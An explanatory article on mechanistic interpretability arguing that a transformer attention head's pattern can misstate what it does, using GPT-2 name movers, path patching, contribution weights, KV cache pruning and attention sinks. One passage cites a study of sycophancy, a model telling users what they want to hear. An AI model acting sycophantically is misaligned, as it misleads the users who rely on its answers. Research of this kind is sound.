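# Attention heads whose attention pattern misrepresents their causal function

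## What an attention pattern shows and what it leaves out

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. Its attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 Small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that interpretability researchers have studied closely, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. L10H7 refers to head 7 in layer 10, both counted from zero.

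At each position in a text, an attention head gives a weight to every position it can attend to, which in a language model means the current position and all earlier ones. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The full grid of weights is the head's attention pattern. The pattern is easy to extract and plot, and it often seems to explain what the head does. For example, if a head puts most of its weight on a person's name at the end of a sentence, it seems natural to describe the head as fetching the name.

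A label based on a head's attention pattern can be wrong. In documented cases, a head attends to the expected token but lowers the model's confidence in that token, reads almost no information from it, or passes on its position instead of its identity. Other heads do what their pattern suggests, but the model performs nearly as well without them.

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace the habit of inferring a head's function from its attention pattern to work from around 2019, when Clark and colleagues found heads that link a verb to its direct object ("baked" to "cake"). In the same year, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could yield identical predictions. Despite this criticism, researchers looking for "visual" heads in models that read both images and text still mostly rank heads by how much attention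 they send to the relevant part of the image, as Kadir and Sonntag (2026) report in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* Such labels also depend on the chosen thresholds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles to heads from attention statistics, and halving or doubling its thresholds changes 7 to 35% of the labels. Better thresholds would not solve the problem, because a head has two parts and only one of them produces the pattern.

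### Where a head reads, and what it writes

The model keeps a running vector for every position, called the residual stream. It starts as a numerical encoding of the token. In each layer, the attention heads and then the MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time, read the current vector and add their results to it. No component can overwrite the stream, so a component can erase earlier information only by adding its negative.

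A head at position *i* first computes how much to read from each visible position *j*. It multiplies the stream vector at *i* by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query, and the vector at each *j* by a matrix $W_K$ to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, is the score for that pair. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to give the weights $a_{ij}$, which make up the whole attention pattern.

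To produce its output, the head multiplies each visible stream vector $x_j$ by a third matrix, $W_V$, averages the results with the weights $a_{ij}$, and multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, which brings it back to the size of the stream. All these steps are linear, so they fit on one line. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with vectors as rows and bias terms left out:

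$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The vector $x_j W_V W_O$ is what position *j* would add to the stream if it received all the attention. It is called the projected value vector here. The head's output is then a weighted average of projected value vectors. (In practice a head reads a rescaled copy of the stream, because a normalisation step comes first.)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the two parts their usual names in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_V$ and $W_O$ form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given where it attends. They call the choice of source "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes it. The pattern gives $a_{ij}$ but does not constrain $W_V W_O$. Flipping the sign of a head's OV circuit, or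 shrinking it to nearly zero, would not change that head's pattern on the same text.

The effects of this separation can be seen in small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer, in which a head links the token it attends from, the token it attends to, and the token whose probability it changes. A head can learn the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". But the OV circuit's output depends only on "keep", not on the token attending to it, so the head raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both places. It therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The rows for "in" and "at" in the attention pattern look alike and give the same output, although only half of that output is right for each row.

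"The token a head attends to" is shorthand for a position, and by the middle layers the vector at that position includes whatever earlier heads have added. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case in which an early head records at each position which token came before. A later head that attends to that position can copy that record without copying information about the token itself. A head also can't copy the whole vector. According to Elhage and colleagues, a head often works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The OV circuit therefore discards most of the vector at the attended position, and the attention pattern does not show which part it keeps.

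An attention pattern shows which positions could have contributed to the head's output at a given point in the text. A position with zero weight contributed nothing to that output.

### From the output to the prediction

After the last layer the model multiplies the final stream vector by one more matrix, the unembedding $W_U$. The result is one score per token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum of everything the components added, so is each logit. Ferrando and colleagues use this to give every head its own share. For an attended position *j* and a candidate next token *w*, the share that reaches the logit through the head is

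$$a_{nj}\, x_j W_V W_O W_U[w]$$

where *n* is the last position and $W_U[w]$ is the column of the unembedding that belongs to *w*. They call this direct logit attribution. The pattern supplies the first factor. The share can be large, tiny or negative whatever that factor is, as long as it is not zero.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers usually report the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A difference of *d* makes the right answer $e^d$ times as probable as the wrong one.

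### One pattern, four heads

Suppose a residual stream has three coordinates, which mean "Mary", "John" and "stands in the first slot". A head at the end of a sentence gives weight 0.8 to a position whose vector is (2, 0, 1), which represents the name Mary in the first slot. The remaining 0.2 goes to positions that contribute nothing. The unembedding uses the first coordinate as the logit of "Mary" and the second as the logit of "John", and doesn't use the third. We compare four OV maps for this head, where diag(*a*, *b*, *c*) multiplies the three coordinates by *a*, *b* and *c*.

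| OV map ($W_V W_O$) | What the head writes | Direct change in logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" |
|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1, 0) | (1.6, 0, 0) | +1.6 |
| diag(−1, −1, 0) | (−1.6, 0, 0) | −1.6 |
| 0.02 × identity | (0.032, 0, 0.016) | +0.032 |
| diag(0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0 |

The attention pattern is identical in all four rows.

With diag(1, 1, 0), the head copies "Mary", making it about five times as probable relative to "John". The label "fetches the name" is right for this sentence but may not hold for other words, since a head that copies "Mary" might fail to copy "Ahmed" or "Tuesday".

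With the map diag(−1, −1, 0), the head suppresses the token it attends to. The probability of "Mary" relative to "John" falls by a factor of five, and stronger attention makes the drop larger. The label is the opposite of what the head does, so the question is whether the head raises or lowers the logit of the token it attends to.

If the matrix is 0.02 times the identity, the head's output has the right direction but a negligible effect, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by about 3%. How much a position contributes therefore depends on the length of its projected value vector as well as its attention weight. A position with a weight of 0.1 and a long projected value vector can contribute more than one with a weight of 0.8 and a short vector.

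With the last map, diag(0, 0, 1), the head writes a substantial vector that carries the slot but no name. Calling it a name-fetching head correctly identifies where it reads from but not what it copies. Describing the head correctly requires finding out which property of the attended position it copies.

A good label accounts for what the attention pattern leaves out. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by two properties, tested on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token A recurs, the head must attend to the token B that followed A earlier, and its output must raise the logit of B. The attention pattern shows only the first property. A head with that property alone has an induction pattern, but it may resemble any row of the table.

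### A test sentence

The row with the slot also shows a limit of direct logit attribution. The head in that row contributes nothing directly to either logit, but it may still be essential, because a later head can read the slot coordinate and use it to determine where to attend. Detecting this kind of influence requires an experiment on the running model, using a task with a clear right answer.

The most common task in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), which comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. To solve the task, a model has to find the names, detect that one of them occurs twice, and output the other. The sentences came from 15 templates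 filled with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A sentence with that difference makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

IOI is useful for studying misleading attention patterns because the same names can appear in either order. An experimenter can therefore vary a name and its position independently, although the two usually go together.

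### Ablation and path patching

The crudest experiment is ablation, which replaces a head's output with something uninformative and measures how the prediction changes. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it is arbitrary. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the head's function. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and suspected this was the reason. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of texts.

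The choice of reference set matters because an average removes whatever varies across the texts and keeps whatever they share. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, so averaging over IOI sentences would keep the signal that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names and no repeats.

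Ablation measures a total effect. When a head's output changes, every later component that reads it may change as well, and the final logits register all of this at once. The part that reaches the logits without passing through later heads is the head's direct effect. To isolate it, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which for one head goes as follows:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on its counterpart with three random names, and store the output of every head in both runs.
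2. Run the IOI sentence again, holding all heads at their stored IOI outputs, except for the head under study, which gets its output from the counterpart.
3. Let the MLPs recompute as usual, and compare the logit difference with that of the original run.

No other head's output can change in response, so the change comes from the one head alone. It includes any part that travels through the MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out. An experimenter can also choose an end point other than the logits, for example by sending the altered output only to the queries of one later head and letting everything downstream of that head recompute normally. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to arbitrary sets of paths through a network.

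In the three-coordinate example, patching the path from the slot head to the logits would have no effect, but patching the path from the slot head to a later head's queries could have a large one. This contrast indicates that a head supplies information to other heads rather than directly to the prediction.

Wang and colleagues patched the direct path from each head in GPT-2 Small to the logits and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which they call name movers, raise the logit difference. These heads attend strongly to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.59. Two others, the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to names but lower the logit difference. GPT-2 Small therefore contains examples of the first two rows of the table.

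### When the output is right and removal changes little

An OV map alone cannot represent a fifth case. Suppose the head has the map diag(1, 1, 0), so that amount, sign and content all agree with the label, but the model still answers "Mary" after the experimenter removes the head.

Duplication alone does not fully explain this, because head outputs add up in the residual stream. If two heads each write (1.6, 0, 0), removing one lowers the logit difference by 1.6 even though the other remains. An experimenter who counts only correct answers can miss this loss, since "Mary" is still ahead when the difference falls from 3.2 to 1.6. A later head can also compensate by writing more when the first one is missing. Wang and colleagues describe an idealised version, in which a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines their results with a logical OR, so that removing either circuit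 has no effect but removing both does. Something close to this happens in GPT-2 Small, where knocking out all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. For such a head, one has to ask whether the model needs that particular head or just some head that does the same work.

Removing a head can have little effect either because the head writes nothing relevant or because other heads compensate for its removal. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), reports that L26H12 in the model it examines shifts its attention more than any other head when the prompt sets up a sycophantic persona, but that removing it barely changes the output. The paper interprets the shift as a consequence of a state that earlier layers had already written into the residual stream. That is plausible, but the removal result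 alone would look much the same if other heads had compensated for the loss of L26H12.

The mismatch also appears in large models and across many heads at once. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which should continue with "risk". They identified "novelty heads", which attend to the one symbol that stands out. Here that symbol is the answer, so the attention pattern suggests that these heads matter for the task. But in Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best fitted this profile lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically took it below 50%. Across 17 models, removing novelty heads also did less damage on average than removing random ones. The profile is loose, since nearly half of all heads met it at the researchers' threshold,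 and they state that the name describes attention, not an established function. Attention to the answer was therefore a poor guide to which heads the task depends on, though the result does not show whether novelty heads write little, write something irrelevant, or have their work taken over by other heads when they are removed.

Attention patterns can still help find heads that matter. Kadir and Sonntag selected sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, by how much attention each head sent to the relevant image region. When they changed only the point in the text from which they measured this attention, a median of 49 of the 100 heads stayed the same. They then blocked each set from attending to the image and gave the model multiple-choice questions about photographs. Blocking heads chosen by attention from the words of a request such as "Find the truck" cut the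 probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points, far more than blocking random heads from the same layers. Blocking heads chosen by attention from the last token of the prompt had no more effect than blocking random ones.

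## Measuring how much a head takes from the token it attends to

A head's output is a sum of weighted vectors, one for each token, so one can check the head's label by measuring how much of the sum comes from the token the label names. The token's attention weight is the easiest estimate of that share. In 2019, researchers using models simpler than a transformer debated whether attention weights explain anything.

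### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained models to classify texts and answer questions. Most of these models used a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the LSTM's vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Researchers often displayed such a model's attention weights as a heatmap over the words and took the brightest words as the reasons for the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that this reading is justified only if the weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and different weights produce different predictions.

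Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how fast the output changes with the input word) and by leave-one-out score (how far the output moves when the word is missing). They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Attention and gradients had an average τ of about 0.44 on movie reviews from the IMDb website, about 0.35 on single sentences from reviews, and slightly below zero on one synthetic question-answering task. On average, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed better with each other than with attention. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that handles each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.67. This is probably because an LSTM mixes information between positions, so the vector at a word's position no longer represents that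 word alone. The same is true of the vectors in the middle layers of a transformer.

To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace held the vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had most of the attention. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within a small margin of its original value (0.01 for classification). For one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", yet the model's output was 0.01 both times. For many texts, the difference they found was close to the mathematical maximum. One exception was hospital records that the model classified as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few decisive words.

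Such a result can arise because different weights can give the same output. If every position had the same vector, any set of weights would give the same average. The vectors in a trained LSTM differ, but a two-class model reduces their average to a single number, which many sets of weights can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made this point in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reach one number, separately for each review. The search also did not require a trained model to produce the weights it found. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

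Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests of their own:

- They retrained the classifiers with equal weights on all words. On news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention hardly matters for that task and the task can't settle the dispute. On the diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary anyway. For the non-diabetic records they varied a lot, which makes the very different weights found by Jain and Wallace's search less surprising there.
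- They trained whole models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. The loss for each text was $\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$, where the first term measures the distance between the two models' predictions, the second the distance between their weights, and λ sets the balance. Such models exist and score as well as the originals, but in most cases their weights could not move as far as in the search on single texts.
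- They froze the attention weights and gave them to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On IMDb this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones.

The last test is good evidence that trained attention weights contain information about which words are useful. The adversarial weights mostly lack this information, though on one of the four datasets they did as well as the originals. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing, and their own adversarial models confirmed that quite different weights can produce the same prediction. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that anyone looking for the one faithful explanation should be cautious. The heatmap is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses.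 Neither team measured the vectors that the weights multiply.

Other work from the period moved towards combining the weight with a second quantity. Serrano and Smith (2019) removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model changed its decision. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better order than the weight alone, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone should worry about attention when methods for scoring input words already exist, and *Order in the Court* (2021) also takes up this question. The objection is fair if the aim is to explain a whole model's prediction from its input, but it has less force for a single head, because the attention weight is one factor in the head's output and the other is just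 as easy to compute.

### Weight times length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each weighted vector in the sum. Writing $\tilde v_j = x_j W_V W_O$ for the projected value vector of position *j*, the measure is

$$\|a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\| = a_{ij}\,\|\tilde v_j\|$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary Euclidean length. Weights alone give the same ranking only if all the projected value vectors are equally long.

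They tested this on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT attends to the words on both sides of a position and learns by filling in masked words. The version they used has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They gave it 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia, with a classification marker at the start of each pair and a separator marker after each paragraph. Within a head, the standard deviation of the projected value vectors' lengths averaged 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

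The variation was not random. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that BERT's heads put a great deal of attention on the separators and on punctuation, but that changing the attention to the separators had little effect on the model's predictions. They suspected that a head attends to a separator when it has nothing useful to collect. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same large weights, but the projected value vectors at those positions were short, so the products were small. Across all heads, the rank correlation between a position's weight and the length of its vector was:

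| Token at the attended position | Rank correlation of weight and length |
|---|---|
| Separator marker | −0.69 |
| Classification marker | −0.34 |
| Comma or period | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

For separators, then, the length of the vector tends to cancel the attention weight. For ordinary words, the length and the weight are almost unrelated.

BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, but about the same attention. The rank correlation with a word's frequency rank was 0.75 for vector length and 0.06 for attention, or 0.69 and 0.28 with markers and punctuation left out. A researcher who looked only at attention would therefore miss most of the difference in how BERT's heads treat "the" and a rare noun.

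These results come from an older model that reads in both directions, but they were an early demonstration that the correction matters. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether it improves word matching between languages, which people can check. They trained a German-to-English translation model and matched each English word the model was reading to the German word with the largest score. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using weight times vector length. Some of the errors with attention weights occurred because the end-of-sentence marker received high weights despite having a short vector.

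In the same experiment, when the researchers matched German words to the English word the model was about to produce, the layer that wrote the longest vectors had an error rate of 83.0%, compared with an average of 62.9% over all layers. They left the reason to future work. Evidently, a layer that writes long vectors does not always draw them from the word a researcher expects.

Attention weights can also make a token look less important than it is. In *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, Bricken and Pehlevan (2021) found many value vectors in GPT-2 that receive very little attention but are long enough to dominate the weighted sum. They also trained a GPT-2 model with value vectors of equal length, which makes the weights easier to interpret, and its performance did not change. Models in common use don't have this constraint, and even vectors of equal length can point in different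 directions.

### Adding direction

The lengths of two vectors don't determine whether they add up or cancel out. If a head gives equal weight to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), weight times length assigns both positions a substantial share, although the head's output is zero.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by measuring how far each weighted vector points along the head's actual output. If $o_i$ is the output at position *i*, the contribution weight of position *j* is

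$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The second form separates three factors: the attention weight, the length of the projected value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between the two. The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

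Contribution weights sum to 1 over the visible positions, as attention weights do. This is because the weighted vectors add up to $o_i$, so their dot products with $o_i$ add up to $\|o_i\|^2$. Unlike attention weights, contribution weights can be negative or larger than 1. A negative value means that the position's weighted vector has a component opposite to the head's output, $o_i$.

For example, a head might attend to three positions with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their projected value vectors are (−0.1, 0.1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying by the weights gives (−0.07, 0.07), (0.4, 0) and (0.1, 0.1), which sum to the output (0.43, 0.17). The squared length of this output is 0.43² + 0.17² ≈ 0.214. The dot product of the first position's weighted vector with the output is −0.07 × 0.43 + 0.07 × 0.17 ≈ −0.018, and dividing by 0.214 gives a contribution of about −0.09.

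| Position | Attention weight | Weight times length | Cosine with output | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

This head attends mostly to position 1. Ranking the positions by weight times length puts position 1 last, not far behind position 3. The contribution weights show that position 1 slightly opposes the output, and that 80% of the output comes from a position that receives a fifth of the attention.

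Computing all of this for a real head takes one run of the model. The researcher saves the attention weights and the normalised stream vectors that enter the layer, then computes the rest from $W_V$ and $W_O$ (and the bias terms, if the model has them). A contribution weight describes one head at one point in one text, so it makes sense to compute it at the positions where the label is supposed to apply.

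A head's contribution weights always sum to 1, so they do not measure how much the head writes. In the earlier comparison of four OV maps, only the attended position contributed anything, so its contribution weight is exactly 1 for every map, including the one that scales everything by 0.02. Cunningham and Cirone's second version of the weights keeps each head's weighted vectors but replaces $o_i$ with the combined output of all heads in the layer, so the contributions sum to 1 over all heads and positions. A head whose output is tiny compared with the rest of the layer then gets contributions near zero. This version compares heads only within one layer, so a head can still look important in a layer that adds little to the stream.

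An older alternative measures the distance between each projected value vector and the output, on the assumption that positions whose vectors are closer to the output contributed more. Cunningham and Cirone object that this distance cannot distinguish a vector that reinforces the output from one that opposes it, and that the distances do not add up to a meaningful total.

### Testing the measures by removing tokens

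A measure of contribution is useful if the tokens it ranks highly are the ones the model needs. Cunningham and Cirone tested this in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, on mathematical word problems from the GSM8K dataset and on educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. They compared four measures:

1. the attention weight;
2. the weight times the length of the projected value vector;
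3. the same product divided by the length of the layer's output;
4. the absolute value of the contribution to the layer's output.

For each head, they averaged a token's score over all later positions. They then removed a fraction of the tokens by setting their projected value vectors to zero, one layer after another, so that each change also affected the layers above. They measured the damage as the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text worse. If the score is a good measure, removing the highest-scoring tokens should do a lot of damage and removing the lowest-scoring ones should do little.

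On GSM8K, contribution weights did best in both directions, in all four models and at every removal rate, and raw attention did worst. Multiplying by length helped, dividing by the output's length helped slightly more, and taking the direction into account helped most. The order was largely the same on FineWeb-Edu. When Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens across the whole network instead of layer by layer, the results became less stable and the advantage of contribution weights shrank. They also removed low-scoring tokens while Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from benchmarks such as MMLU and BoolQ, and contribution weights let them remove more tokens before accuracy fell.

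The main comparison left out attention sinks, which are positions (usually the first) that receive a lot of attention whatever they contain. Cunningham and Cirone protected these from removal because deleting them does disproportionate harm, which would have made the attention-based rankings look worse than they are for ordinary words. The main result therefore applies only to the remaining tokens.

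The test used the absolute value of each contribution, so it confirms that the size of a contribution is informative but does not test whether the sign is. It also averaged over many heads and texts. The result is a good reason to prefer contribution weights as a general tool, but a particular head can still depend on a token with a small contribution weight.

A regression shows how far attention alone falls short of the full measure. In Llama-3.1-8B on FineWeb-Edu, Cunningham and Cirone predicted contribution weights from one factor, or from the product of two, and computed R², the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for. For tokens after the first position the results were:

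| Prediction from | R² |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.449 |
| Relative length | 0.000 |
| Cosine with the output | 0.028 |
| Attention × relative length | 0.579 |
| Attention × cosine | 0.834 |

Attention is the best single predictor but accounts for less than half of the variation. The 0.834 comes from attention and cosine without length, so direction adds considerably more than length. On GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 0.455 for attention, 0.587 for attention with length, and 0.863 for attention with cosine. For the first position, attention accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The product of all three factors would give an R² of 1 because it defines the contribution weight, so the regression describes which factors vary most. The removal tests provide the evidence that contributions matter to the model.

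Attention cannot replace the cosine, because the two are nearly independent. On a logarithmic scale, the attention weight had a correlation of only 0.15 with the size of the cosine and −0.29 with the relative length. The cosine averaged close to zero over randomly sampled pairs of tokens, so many of the vectors a head adds up are roughly at right angles to the result or point against it. Contributions are therefore concentrated on fewer tokens than attention is. Cunningham and Cirone measured this using entropy, which is higher for a more even spread, and left out the first position. In the Llama model, the entropy was 2.61 for attention, 2.58 for weight times length and 2.27 for contributions.

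### Scores for pruning stored keys and values

While generating text, a language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This cache grows with the text, which gives engineers who run these models a practical reason to measure how much each token matters. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) explains that eviction methods hold the cache to a fixed size by scoring each token and keeping only the tokens with the highest scores.

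The H2O method, from 2023, scores a token by the total attention it receives from later tokens. This score has the same weakness as the attention pattern. According to *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026), Cai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that such scores ignore the values. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) advises against judging tokens by attention alone and recommends also using the lengths of keys and values, which it describes as a strong signal that takes little compute.

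The simplest correction is the one Kobayashi and colleagues used. *DepthKV* (2026) compares H2O's score with a version multiplied by the length of the value vector. *AhaKV* (2025) adjusts accumulated attention by the squared length, averaged over neighbouring tokens because the raw lengths vary too much from one token to the next. *DistillCache* (2026) uses the length as one of five features that describe a token. The others are its average attention, the variation of that attention across heads, its position, and how concentrated attention is for the queries that read it.

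*PagedEviction* (2025) ranks tokens without using attention weights. It divides the length of each token's value vector by the length of its key vector, relying on an earlier observation that tokens with short keys tend to receive more attention. It avoids attention weights partly because keeping a running total of them would require changes to the optimised code that computes attention.

These scores use the length of the value vector before it is multiplied by $W_O$. That matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a long value vector may still add little to the stream. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) includes $W_O$ in its score. This puts all heads of a layer on a common scale, so their tokens can be compared directly and heads with influential tokens can keep more of them. The argument is similar to the one for Cunningham and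 Cirone's second version, in which all heads of a layer share one total.

A good pruning score still doesn't identify a head's function. The method decides which tokens to discard before the model has generated the later positions that will use the cache, so the direction of those positions' outputs is still unknown. A token can be worth keeping in the cache even if it plays no part in the prediction a researcher is trying to explain.

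### Later heads and logits

A contribution weight measures every vector along the direction of the head's own output. Later components may read other directions. If a component reads the stream along a direction *u*, the share that position *j* supplies to it through the head is

$$\frac{a_{ij}\,\langle \tilde v_j, u\rangle}{\langle o_i, u\rangle}$$

provided the denominator isn't zero. Setting *u* equal to $o_i$ gives back the contribution weight.

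Other choices of *u* can reverse the ranking. Suppose a later head reads only the second coordinate in the example with three positions. The output along that coordinate is 0.17, of which position 1 provides 0.07 (about 41%) and position 3 provides 0.1. Position 2 provides nothing, even though its contribution weight was 0.80 and position 1's was −0.09.

A short projected value vector does not prove that a token is irrelevant, because a later head can amplify a small signal if its query or key matrix is sensitive to that direction. Cunningham and Cirone found a related effect at the first position, where the vectors are already short but shrinking them further steadily raised the model's perplexity. A low score on any of these measures gives reason to doubt a label but does not refute it.

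The sign of a contribution weight shows only whether a position agrees with the rest of the head's output, not whether the head makes a token more likely. Suppose position 2 in the example holds the name "Mary", and the unembedding vector for "Mary" is (−1, 0). The head then lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.43, and 0.40 of that comes from position 2. If the unembedding vector were (1, 0), the head would raise the logit by the same amount. The contribution weight is 0.80 in both cases, so a head can suppress the token it attends to even when that token's contribution weight is large and positive.

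## Heads that put most of their attention on the first token

In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, the first position of a text receives about 71% of all attention, averaged over heads and positions. It usually holds a start marker, a special token that begins every input and has no content of its own. Heads get much less of their information from this position than their attention suggests. Cunningham and Cirone computed contribution weights, which account for the length and direction of the projected value vectors as well as attention, and found that the first position supplied only about 14% of a layer's output on average.

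### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

A head's softmax weights must sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to the head. If the head spread its attention evenly, it would still add the average of the value vectors to the residual stream, and these don't cancel out because the value vectors of ordinary tokens partly share a direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between two of them is about 0.2. If many vectors of length 1 all have that cosine with one another, their average has a length of about √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

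A head's output can be much smaller when most of its attention goes to a position with a short projected value vector. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to a start marker whose vector has length 0.1, and the rest to tokens whose vectors have length 1. Its output has a length of at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. If the 0.95 went to a token with a vector of length 1 instead, the output's length would be at least 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90.

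The converse also holds. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, study models that process images, but their bound applies to any softmax head. If a position *s* receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, the output is no longer than δ, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\|\tilde v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the attention weight on *s* is 0.95, the output has length 0.05 and the longest vector has length 1, then the vector at *s* can be no longer than about 0.105. A head that attends almost entirely to one position and writes almost nothing must therefore have a short vector at that position.

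### From separators to attention sinks

Clark and colleagues suggested this use of attention in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) and called it a "no-op", the programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention went to the separator marker. One head had a specific grammatical function that applied only to nouns, and from other words it attended mostly to the separator.

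Xiao and colleagues coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted models to generate very long texts while storing only the keys and values of recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens were no longer stored, and that keeping just four of them brought it back down. Xiao and colleagues also trained two 160-million-parameter models, one with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training text. That model needed only its sink token to stay stable, while the ordinary model needed several initial tokens.

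Deleting the first tokens from the key-value cache removes their value vectors and also forces the softmax to redistribute their attention to other positions. Those positions have longer value vectors, so heads that wrote almost nothing begin to write a lot. The result therefore does not mean that the model needs the content of the first tokens.

The first position is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024), its keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens, but it still gets high attention scores because the angle between its key and the queries is small. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues also created sinks at arbitrary positions by changing which tokens could attend to which, or by amplifying the variance of a chosen token's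 representation.

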